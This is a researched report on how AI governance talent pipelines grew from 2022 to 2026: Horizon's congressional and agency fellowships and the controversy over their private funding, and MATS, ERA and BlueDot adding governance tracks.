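Horizon was growing from a very small base, with classes of 15 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. The size of the 2024 class has to be estimated from totals. Founders Pledge counted more than 50 placements while Antony Blinken was still secretary of state, so before late January 2025. Subtracting the first two classes leaves more than 15, so the third class was probably at least about as big as the first.

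### Why an outside group can pay a government worker

A charity can pay someone to help run a federal program. In executive agencies, the usual legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets certain outside employers assign staff to a federal agency, normally for up to two years with a possible extension.

Congress originally passed the Act to strengthen state and local governments, as Cui and colleagues recount, and most of the early assignments sent federal officials to help them. Within about five years, agencies were also using it to bring in experts. A 1978 law extended the program to other organizations, including nonprofits concerned with public management.

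The outside employer and the agency sign an agreement covering the work and who pays for it. The expert keeps her job with the outside employer but takes direction from the agency. The government treats her as a federal employee for most purposes, including ethics law. She skips the competitive hiring process and can keep her outside salary, even if it is far above what the agency would pay.

Agencies often pay some or all of the cost of these placements. Georgetown University's *Restoring and Advancing Federal Agencies* describes professors who take a semester or a year away while an agency covers their university salary, and adds that private foundations now help pay for such assignments. Horizon covers the whole salary, so an agency manager with no budget for an AI expert can still get one.

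These assignments are common in science agencies. Cui and colleagues calculate that people on them filled 12.3% of full-time-equivalent positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022. The assignments also helped start new offices. When the Obama administration created a team to apply behavioral science to government programs, all of its original staff were on IPA agreements because Congress had not yet funded the team. Such agreements would appeal to an agency that had a deadline under the AI order and no one to do the work.

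Fellowships in Congress need a different arrangement because the IPA doesn't cover the staffs of individual members and committees. House rules generally bar members from using private money to support their official duties, but House ethics guidance allows fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and don't give an outside interest undue influence. In the Senate, a supervisor must report to the ethics committee when someone works in the office for more than four weeks on an outside salary.

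The American Political Science Association (APSA) has run a congressional fellowship since 1953 and invites other organizations to sponsor fellows through it. Fellows choose their own positions on the staff of a member or committee, according to APSA's *Congressional Fellowship Placements*. Horizon used much the same model for AI experts.

The House's educational test fits this model a bit awkwardly. Fellows do learn how Congress works, but Horizon also promotes them as experts whom government badly needs, and an expert who drafts part of a bill gives the office something valuable. In 2023, people worried about donors' influence criticized both the IPA and Horizon's placements in Congress.

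Even supporters do not think fellows are a lasting solution. Zwetsloot said that government needs its own permanent expertise and that fellowships are too small to supply it. Cui and colleagues agree that temporary assignments can't fundamentally change the federal workforce, but they think that, realistically, nobody would do the job in some cases without them.

### How much growth governments caused

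The cause is clearest where governments created the jobs themselves. Without the British taskforce, no team of government researchers would have been testing frontier models in London in 2024. The AI class of Presidential Innovation Fellows and TechCongress's safety fellowship were both explicit responses to Biden's order. The order also increased AI's share of the US Digital Corps, although that program was already on its third class.

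Horizon's increase from 15 fellows to 20 had very little to do with the Senate forums or the executive order. Open Philanthropy had planned for Horizon to become a separate organization and began recruiting its second class in summer 2022. According to Grantable, which summarizes tax filings, Horizon received a $6.5 million gift through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the gift alone could have paid for more than two years at that rate.

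The 2024 class is harder to judge, but application deadlines offer some evidence. Open Philanthropy closed its first round of applications in mid-September 2021, and Horizon's later deadlines have fallen at the end of August. If the 2023 round kept roughly to this schedule, people applied for the 2024 class before Biden signed his order, so they could have been responding to ChatGPT and general excitement about AI, but not to the order's call for staff. Fellows were matched with offices the next spring, so the order could still have changed which offices wanted them and what work they did.

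A more basic reason to doubt that new demand explains the growth in fellows is that congressional offices already wanted more free experts than they could get. In 2020, TechCongress had seven offers per fellow. More offers don't put more fellows in Congress without additional funding and suitable applicants.

Government interest probably helped with both. Technologists are more likely to take a pay cut for a job that matters to the president, and donors are more likely to fund a program when officials say they need it. Grantable lists the $11.8 million from Good Ventures under 2023 and another $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust under 2024. We can't tell how much of that money Horizon would have received without that interest. Good Ventures works with Open Philanthropy, which had supported the project since 2021, so its gift, at least, looks like a continuation of that support.

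The government also brought in donors from outside the AI safety field. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Commitments from Across Technology Ecosystem* (2024), the White House reported that the Ford Foundation and three other funders had jointly promised $7 million through 2025 to support technology work in the public interest, including $2.25 million in 2024 to strengthen technical routes into public service. Some of this funding might have come without the White House, since foundations can use a government announcement to publicize grants they have already decided to make.

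In summer 2024 the government's own programs, the AI class of innovation fellows and the Digital Corps, put more than 50 people on AI-related work, roughly as many as Horizon had placed across all fields since 2022. But Horizon and TechCongress's one-time program were the ones trying to recruit people to work on risks from advanced AI. The government's interest probably affected their fellows most by giving them more job options afterwards. By late 2024 a fellow could look for a permanent job at a safety institute, which hadn't existed when the first class started, or with one of the chief AI officers that the order had required major agencies to appoint.

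## The dispute over privately funded fellows in government

Horizon was little known before October 13, 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The reporter, Brendan Bordelon, argued that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon's fellows and several think tanks to focus Washington on the danger that AI might one day destroy humanity. He linked the program to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many people in the movement worry a great deal about that danger.

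### What Politico found

Bordelon counted more than a dozen Horizon AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The hosts included the three senators who were helping Schumer run his AI forums. Bordelon also asked the congressional offices what their fellows did.

| Host office | Fellow's field | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (D) | AI | The fellow always works under senior aides and legislative staff |
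| Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | AI | No reply |
| Sen. Todd Young (R) | Biosecurity | The fellow has little to do with AI policy |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | AI, straight from a job at OpenAI | It would not say whether the fellow was working on his AI licensing plan |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works on the committee's AI priorities, under its policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act and later got a permanent job there |

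Open Philanthropy had paid for the first class, but its spokesman, Mike Levine, wouldn't say how much it had spent on fellows since then. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' large gift that year suggests Horizon's connection to Open Philanthropy was still strong.

Open Philanthropy also had ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

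The claim that this network "took over Washington" goes far beyond those facts. Bordelon wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His evidence was a statement on Open Philanthropy's website that fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs of two fellows at a Senate forum. He didn't connect any fellow to a particular provision.

Its clearest example of someone promoting a specific policy is Jeff Alstott, who is not a Horizon fellow but a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. In April 2023, Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. That spring, RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND denied that the money affected its recommendations.

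The claims became stronger as other outlets repeated the story. Four days later, in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Politico had revealed an organization "covertly wielding influence". But Horizon listed its fellows and their host offices on its own website, which Bordelon used as a source.

In further reporting for Semafor, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) put Open Philanthropy's spending on the risks of future AI at over $330 million and traced some of it to IAPS. She also found two new groups that had similar concerns but were funded differently. The founder of one said he was paying for everything himself, and the other relied on anonymous donors from technology and finance. So the Washington groups concerned about extreme risks were not all funded by one donor.

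### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. He told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funders have specific policy interests, or draft laws on subjects where those funders could gain. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

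Horizon isn't the AI industry, but you can see why he said it. Its main donor had invested in Anthropic, Blumenthal's fellow had just left OpenAI, and Zwetsloot had worked there for a few months as a contractor.

Levine said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. As for fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees are quite critical of what they saw there.

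These replies address the concern about profit better than the concern about donors' views. If Moskovitz keeps his promise, a law that helps Anthropic won't make him personally richer, although it would give his philanthropy more to spend. But his foundation clearly has views about AI policy, and that was half of Stretton's complaint. Horizon's funding rule would catch a donor who asked for a particular bill, but not one who has no need to ask because everybody in the field already knows their views.

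On the other hand, Stretton's rule would end a great many congressional fellowships if Congress applied it literally. Foundations rarely pay for experts on subjects they don't care about, and the health foundation whose program inspired TechCongress presumably has opinions on health policy. (Politico mistakenly gives the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as the legal basis for placements in Congress.)

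David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation, backed by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, that paid for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices. His demand is easier to meet than Stretton's, and the programs already meet part of it. For example, TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Alexander Koch on the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and mentions his interest in export controls. Outsiders usually can't find out whose donation pays for which fellow, and donor-advised funds can conceal the original donor completely.

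### Extreme risks and present harms

Some critics worried less about who gained financially than about what Congress would neglect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely anyone thought these events were.

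Even someone who takes extreme risks seriously could accept part of this objection, because it depends mostly on whether attention is limited. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would consider AI seriously only once before moving on, in which case time spent on bioweapons would leave less for civil rights. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss both at once.

Congress has kept paying attention to AI for longer than Venkatasubramanian feared. Schumer's forums had already covered topics well beyond catastrophic risk. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that in 2026 lawmakers were considering both a framework for the most advanced models and the GUARD Act, which would make chatbots verify their users' ages. The idea that Congress had only one chance therefore looks wrong, though this doesn't show whether it divided its time sensibly in 2023.

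Horizon's main answer was that it doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows disagree about them. The claim about screening is hard to reconcile with the program's first announcement, which asked for alignment with Open Philanthropy's longtermist priorities. Bordelon also found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the program would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the program valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

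An applicant can be interested in catastrophic risk and still think it unlikely, so Horizon's statement may be strictly accurate about belief. But the early program did favor people who considered the subject important. By the time Bordelon wrote, that wording no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

There is better evidence for the second half, that fellows disagree. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critical Washington Examiner article from November 2025, nonetheless reports that some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation. It also quotes an anonymous source close to Horizon who had socialized with fellows and heard a wide range of views, which is much weaker evidence than a signed essay. Raji's description of the network as "so homogenous in their ideology"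 doesn't fit all of the fellows, though a few dissenting essays aren't enough to show what most of them think.

Raji also pointed to an imbalance of resources, which disagreement among fellows does not fix. Civil-rights and consumer groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in late September 2023, which Senator Cory Booker attended, but she thought the other side had far more money and was better organized.

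### Would licensing have helped the big companies?

In 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a government license to work on advanced AI. Raji thought experts backed by Open Philanthropy might help get such a plan passed, and that only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would be able to comply.

A safety rule can protect the large companies it was supposed to restrain if complying with it costs smaller competitors a much larger share of their revenue. For example, if a license costs $5 million in tests and lawyers' fees, that is 0.5% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $1 billion, but 50% for a startup that brings in $10 million.

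Levine answered that the rules would apply only to the most advanced models, known as frontier models, so the costs would fall on companies that "already have vast resources". Startups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems would be exempt and might gain an advantage.

Raji and Levine could both be right, about different companies. Startups that have just raised enough money to train their first frontier model are the most likely to compete with OpenAI, and they pay the full cost, while startups that stay below the threshold pay nothing.

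The companies didn't agree on licensing either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". In June 2026 Congress was still working from drafts, including a nearly 270-page framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

### From licensing to export controls

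By 2025 some of the criticism came from the right. The Washington Examiner's article focused on limiting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. The newspaper found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mentioned work on such limits, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government.

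The article's most suggestive case is the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top-end chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in August 2025 after hosting a Horizon fellow, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. His office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

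Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows "span the ideological spectrum", and that host offices decide what fellows do. It had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones. Those numbers are good evidence that Horizon doesn't favor the Democrats, but weaker evidence about whether it favors export controls, which have supporters in both parties.

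In 2026 the argument grew into a broader dispute over effective altruism and its donors. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post story about a Bull Moose Project report, which claimed that a network centered on Coefficient Giving had given out more than $611 million. Pixel Envy calls the story deceptive. The total combines donations to candidates with grants to AI safety organizations, so it doesn't show how much went to fellows.

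That September, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Trump administration officials also criticized effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its senior officials called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The administration objected that the movement stood in the way of American dominance in AI, whereas the main fear in 2023 had been that it would help AI companies write their own rules.

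### Has anyone traced a bill to a donor?

To show that a donor had changed the GAIN AI Act through a fellow, for example, someone would need evidence that the fellow contributed a particular provision, such as a marked-up draft, an email or a colleague's account. They would also have to show that Banks wouldn't have included the provision anyway, which is difficult because many national-security hawks want chip controls without any encouragement from effective altruists.

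A broader study could compare offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one but lost the candidate to another host. Both groups were interested in the subject, so a consistent difference in their later bills would be some evidence that the fellows influenced legislation.

Even then, the fellow might have given her honest opinion. Attributing it to the donor's influence would require proof of an instruction, a promised job, or selection based on her views. Selection seems the most plausible, since a program that picks people who already agree with its donor doesn't need to tell them what to do. An outside researcher could test for it by comparing the views of accepted applicants with those of equally qualified applicants whom Horizon rejected.

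Nobody appears to have published evidence of this kind. Politico showed that fellows had access, and the Washington Examiner showed that some worked on subjects their funders cared about. The lack of proof isn't strong evidence of innocence, because congressional drafts are mostly private and the offices of Blumenthal and Banks didn't answer the obvious question.

It is much easier to show that fellows help write policy. Lars Erik Schonander, a TechCongress fellow, told Roll Call about helping a Senate committee draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research program for small businesses. An office will naturally use the experts it takes on, regardless of who pays them.

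Changes at Horizon are poorly documented. Horizon had removed the wording about catastrophic risks before Politico's article came out, so the removal wasn't a response to the article. Zwetsloot described the rule on donors about seven weeks after the article, but didn't say when Horizon adopted it. Horizon's 2026 call for applicants, as reprinted by Binghamton University, still offers congressional placements and advertises a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni.

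### Why doesn't Congress hire its own experts?

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, considers privately funded technology fellowships broadly good, especially when they lead technical people to stay in government. But he told Transformer that they also expose a weakness. Why rely on the private sector for brainpower, he asked, "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself?"

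Congress used to do more of its own technology analysis. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports for congressional committees over 23 years. A politically balanced board of 12 legislators oversaw the office. Republicans led by Newt Gingrich abolished it in the 1990s as part of a push for smaller government. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old office.

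The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. A new office wouldn't entirely replace fellows, because senators also need people nearby who can draft bills at short notice. More money for committee staff would help meet that need. Hiring 15 specialists at the $130,000 that Horizon pays its mid-level fellows would cost just under $2 million a year before benefits.

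Banning private fellowships before Congress hires its own experts would probably leave its offices more dependent on companies. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, and company briefings already fill some of the gap in expertise. Zwetsloot told Politico that government needs its own permanent experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. TechCongress's founder also thinks the expertise "needs to live in-house".

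The people who run the fellowships largely agree with Kosar. Congress has the power to do what he wants, but he thinks it seems unwilling. Voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, and few politicians will ask for more.

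## Technical programs add governance streams, 2022 to 2026

Horizon and TechCongress took people who understood a technology and taught them how government works. The programs that trained AI safety researchers added policy work later and more hesitantly. By 2026, MATS, which began with alignment research, had a Policy and Governance track. ERA, a smaller research fellowship in Cambridge, England, had by then given most of the places in one of its classes to people working on some kind of governance.

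### MATS looks for governance mentors

MATS started in late 2021 to pair newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. For years its initials stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which left little doubt about the subject. (They now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, which still doesn't mention governance.)

Around the winter 2022–23 cohort, at least some MATS staff thought a separate program would handle governance better. MATS had designed its seminars for technical researchers, and Berkeley is far from Washington. Places were limited, so a governance mentor might displace a good alignment mentor, and GovAI was already training governance researchers. One argument for including governance in MATS was that several of the big AI companies are in the Bay Area and make many of the decisions that matter for governance.

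Any governance track also depended on finding people to lead it. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe how MATS chooses mentors first and then selects scholars to suit them. Under this process, MATS could not offer a governance track without governance researchers willing to supervise, however many people applied.

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, described its search for governance mentors in the comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The first ones MATS supported, in winter 2022–23, were Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, both then at OpenAI. Neither accepted scholars beyond the opening training phase for a full research project. For summer 2023, MATS approached seven handpicked people, and one was interested. It tried again for the following winter, "with little success". It then wrote to 25 researchers in governance, policy and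 national security about the next two cohorts and asked them to tell their colleagues. Seven more people expressed interest.

Kidd thought part of the difficulty was competition from GovAI, IAPS, Horizon, ERA and a RAND fellowship, which were already making good use of the available people. He also suspected that some governance researchers didn't want to associate themselves with a program so close to alignment research and to Berkeley's longtermist and rationalist circles. (The rationalists are a partly online community that tries to reason more carefully and has long worried about AI.) Politico had published its article about Horizon the previous October, so anyone hoping for a career in Washington had a practical reason to be careful.

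### The argument over priorities in 2024

The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 scholars. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, made up 44% of their research. The employers they most wanted to see at a career fair were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Rocket and colleagues planned to reduce interpretability's share and support governance mentors.

Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, thought that plan was too modest and wanted MATS to add many more governance mentors. By then Britain had set up its safety institute, Paul Christiano had joined the American one, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, was moving into technical governance. AI companies could hire and pay for technical talent much more easily than governments could, so he thought policy work needed the help more. He also didn't accept that MATS was simply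 following its scholars' interests, because MATS had chosen both the scholars and their mentors.

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors at MATS, defended the scholars' preferences. He argued that someone who has spent the winter on interpretability will reasonably want to join one of the strongest interpretability teams, several of which are at AI companies. Kidd welcomed the new institutes and said MATS was considering a larger change, but that the availability of mentors was "clearly a limiting constraint". He also wondered whether there were enough governance jobs to justify steering a good machine-learning researcher toward them.

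Kidd explains why MATS had moved slowly but doesn't really address the point about selection. A program with mostly interpretability mentors will attract people who like interpretability, so a survey of them will show little interest in government.

Part of the disagreement was about labels, though. MATS had supported tests for dangerous capabilities for years, and Kidd counted them as indirect contributions to policy. The line between technical and governance work was blurred for applicants too. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, a technical applicant for summer 2024 recalls that reading up on cloud compute governance before the interviews helped.

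### From two listed mentors to a full track

The summer 2024 cohort appears to be the first with a named governance track. In early May, MATS listed two mentors for it, Nico Miailhe of the AI testing company PRISM Eval and Timothy Fist, who worked at two Washington think tanks. Kidd counted four, or six including two who worked mainly on value alignment. The planned research for that summer was 35% interpretability, 27% oversight and control, and 17% evaluations and demonstrations, which left 21% for governance and everything else.

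A year later, MATS (2025) listed mentors from GovAI, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. Kidd had mentioned both GovAI and RAND when explaining why mentors were scarce, so MATS was now recruiting mentors from programs that had been its competitors. The UK institute is harder to classify, because its staff could just as easily supervise technical projects. MATS advertised mentors from all three again for summer 2026.

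| Cohort | All fellows | What is known about governance |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 55 in person | Two mentors, for the training phase only |
| Summer 2023 | Not given | One of seven people approached was interested |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | Little success in finding mentors |
| Summer 2024 | Not given | Named track; four mentors, or six on a broader count |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | Mentors from GovAI, RAND and the UK institute; no total |
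| Summer 2026 | 120 | Two tracks; 20 to 37 offers to people who had chosen at least one of them |

Mentor counts are a poor guide to the number of places. Nanda pointed out that he had ten scholars in winter 2023–24, far more than most mentors.

The last row of the table needs some explanation. In summer 2026 MATS had a Policy & Strategy track and a Technical Governance track, and applicants could choose as many tracks as they liked. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of that round, gives these figures:

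| Track chosen | Applicants | Offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2 |

The two governance rows add up to 37 offers, but anyone who chose both tracks is counted twice. If all 17 people in the first group were also in the second, the total is 20. So between 16% and 29% of the 126 offers went to people who had expressed interest in governance. Some of them may have ended up in an empirical stream, so the share doing governance research was probably toward the lower end of that range, or below it.

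For autumn 2026, MATS reorganized its subjects into seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. The last two were new. Governance work also appeared outside the Policy & Governance track. One stream listed in MATS's *Autumn 2026* combines governance with forecasting and builds on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo co-wrote.

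### Getting into the Policy and Governance track

Until 2026 the mentors in each stream mostly reviewed their own applicants. The summer 2026 round was the first with central review, according to MATS (2026), and language models did much of the early grading. They screened out people who were clearly unsuitable, then scored the remaining applications. (Applicants, for their part, may not use a language model to write any of their application unless a particular test allows it.)

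Policy and governance applicants had their own scoring system. It combined research skills with analytical communication, while the system for empirical applicants combined research skills with programming and mathematics. Policy and governance applicants also received separate ratings for how relevant their experience was to policy and to technical work, so a lawyer with no coding experience could still score well on policy relevance.

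MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* compares these scores with the mentors' decisions. When one Policy & Strategy applicant ranked by a mentor is compared with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant has the higher score about 71% of the time. The figure is 75% for Technical Governance, and guessing would get 50%.

Some applicants also took a writing test, roughly the counterpart of the coding tests on the empirical side. It did much worse, at 53%, barely better than guessing. But only 82 people took it, and the plausible range runs from 38% to 69%, so the test might still be useful. These applicants had also reached a late stage of selection, and tests tend to look weaker once the weakest candidates are gone. Agreement with mentors shows only how well a test predicts who gets in. MATS ran the numbers before the fellows had done any research, so it could not yet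 check whether the test predicted good research.

MATS seems to have relied less on central testing in the next rounds. For autumn, it planned standardized assessments for "certain tracks". For the January 2027 cohort, it gives central assessments only to Empirical applicants, who may face a coding test of three to five hours. Other applicants who pass the first stage go directly to choosing streams.

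In the Policy and Governance application for that cohort, due September 6, 2026, applicants write two long answers of about 200 to 600 words and name two references. They may also give a few short answers for the track. They take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who get through then apply to individual streams and rank them. Most streams have short questions, but some require a research proposal.

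From October to early November, the mentors read these applications, and many set their own interviews or tests. They rank the applicants they'd like to work with, and MATS matches these rankings with the applicants' own. A good general record may therefore not be enough, because an applicant needs a particular mentor to want to work with them, much as a doctoral student needs a supervisor.

Winter fellows get $19,200, free housing and food, and up to $24,000 worth of computing. A governance fellow writing a legal analysis will use little of the computing, but one building a test for AI models might need it.

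Fellows in every track have had the same main assignment, a research plan written partway through the program. The plan describes how AI could cause some harm and how the fellow's project would make that harm less likely. In the summer 2025 round, it also helped decide who could stay for another 6 to 12 months. Reviewers graded each plan without knowing who had written it and combined that grade with the mentor's recommendation.

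The extension can turn a ten-week project into most of a year's work. It paid $7,680 a month for autumn 2026. MATS says in its call for applicants that over 80% of fellows receive an extension. Elsewhere it gives a different measure, roughly 80% of fellows who apply for one. Neither percentage is specific to governance.

### Treaties, insurance and congressional oversight

The track's projects vary a lot in how technical they are. One stream is about verification, which means checking that people use AI chips only in ways the rules allow. If two rival governments agreed to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, each would want to inspect the other's data centers, but neither would want to reveal what it runs in its own. A fellow might look for a measurement that shows whether a data center is complying with the limit without revealing what it runs.

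The mentor for that stream lives in Washington and meets fellows remotely, which weakens the old objection that Berkeley is too far from government. In May 2026, MATS's description of the stream also included a project on tracking job losses caused by AI. These losses are hard to track because a company that replaces staff with software may call it a restructuring, while one that has lost customers may blame AI to make itself look better. By August, the stream's description in MATS's updated list covered only verification.

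Another stream on the May list was about insurance. Its mentor expects that after an AI disaster the federal government would have to pay for much of the damage whether it had planned to or not, and wants a good scheme ready beforehand.

Suppose a company's model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. If the government covers the rest for free, the company gets a subsidy worth $90 million a year. If the government charges $90 million a year for the cover, and less when the company makes its model safer, the company has a reason to care about the whole risk.

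The weak point is the one-in-a-thousand figure, because nobody can reliably estimate it. The mentor wanted people who know mechanism design, the part of economics about writing rules that still work when everyone acts in their own interest. Fellows on the technical version would spend their first week deciding which theoretical questions to answer and which surveys to run.

The August list added a stream on how Congress could keep control over an executive branch that uses AI to work much faster. If AI lets an agency make decisions in a day that used to take months, the committee that oversees it can't read them all. One idea is an AI auditor that could examine an agency's records while protecting private information. These projects usually end in a public report, and some fellows also talk to policymakers. Another stream, closer to the technical governance described earlier, covers AI auditing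 and standards for evaluating models.

### ERA, Astra and other research programs

ERA gave governance a much larger share of its places than MATS did. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists 28 people, apparently the 2024 class, with 11 in technical governance, 9 in AI governance and 8 in technical safety, so 71% were in governance of some kind. Akash had cited ERA as his example of what MATS could become, and said about two-thirds of its fellows would work on governance.

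ERA had governance fellows by 2023. Claire Dennis, who is profiled in ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, spent her fellowship that year studying what the United Nations could do to govern foundation models. In the later class, three of the nine AI governance fellows studied who should pay when AI causes harm, including whether developers should be liable even if they weren't careless.

The percentages are less exact than they look because the headings are loose. Nathalie Maria Kirch studied whether different attacks on language models exploit the same mechanisms, which many people would call technical safety, but ERA put her under technical governance. It put Alejandro Ortega, who evaluated ways to make chips destroy themselves, under AI governance. A stricter count could move several people from governance to technical safety, or the reverse.

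Rocket and colleagues report that Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran its Astra Fellowship alongside the winter 2023–24 MATS program and paid the same stipend. Astra has included work on AI strategy and governance as well as technical research. The two programs competed for some of the same people, and one MATS scholar said Astra would have been their alternative.

SPAR began in Berkeley in 2023 and matches students and professionals with mentors, some of whom offer policy projects. It is part-time and remote, so people can try governance research without leaving a job or a degree. Pivotal, now in London, grew out of a Swiss fellowship on existential risks and takes both technical and governance researchers.

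AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, is older than any of these. It forms small teams around projects that their leaders propose, so it covers governance whenever a leader proposes it. By 2024 its projects included legal work and campaigns to restrict AI, which are much closer to advocacy than most of what MATS or ERA supports.

### BlueDot's governance course

Many applicants to these programs had first taken a course from what became BlueDot Impact. The course started as AGI Safety Fundamentals, which combined alignment readings compiled by Ngo with weekly small-group discussions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) A governance version with its own readings followed in early 2022, and BlueDot became a separate organization later that year.

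A course like this can grow faster than a research fellowship because a discussion leader needs to know the readings and keep a conversation going, while a mentor has to judge whether a research question is worth three months of work. So the shortage of governance researchers that held MATS back was less of a problem for BlueDot.

MATS's changing requirements are a rough guide to how much the governance course came to matter. In 2022 MATS expected applicants to know the alignment readings but not the governance ones. In 2024 it still described its ideal applicant as having the equivalent of the alignment course, though it accepted experience in governance research. By 2025 it listed the governance course as useful preparation for policy applicants, along with government jobs and good writing.

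BlueDot has since compressed the course from about two months of evening readings to six full days in the 2026 version. The shorter format suits someone who can take a week off work, but it leaves participants much less time to think between sessions or find out whether they enjoy writing about policy.

### Why did technical programs add governance?

The shortage of mentors is the best-documented factor, but it explains when programs added governance streams, not why. MATS was trying to find governance mentors a year and a half before it had a named track. The shortage also seems to have eased, since 115 prospective mentors applied to MATS for summer 2025 and it accepted 57, though it's unclear how many of the 115 worked on governance.

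MATS mostly explains its governance work with reasons about AI itself. Besides its point about problems that aren't purely technical, it says that decisions in the next 6 to 12 months will shape what companies build and what governments require, which is a reason to do governance research whether or not anyone is hiring. The same sentence appeared in both May and August 2026, so the period it refers to had moved later.

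Employers had some influence. Kidd wrote in 2024 that he wanted to help the US institute recruit, and he was in touch with MATS alumni at the British one. But the institutes mainly needed technical people, whom MATS already trained. His doubts about the number of policy jobs suggest that employers weren't asking MATS for policy researchers. Government interest probably had more influence through Akash's argument that the field was moving toward policy and MATS shouldn't be left behind.

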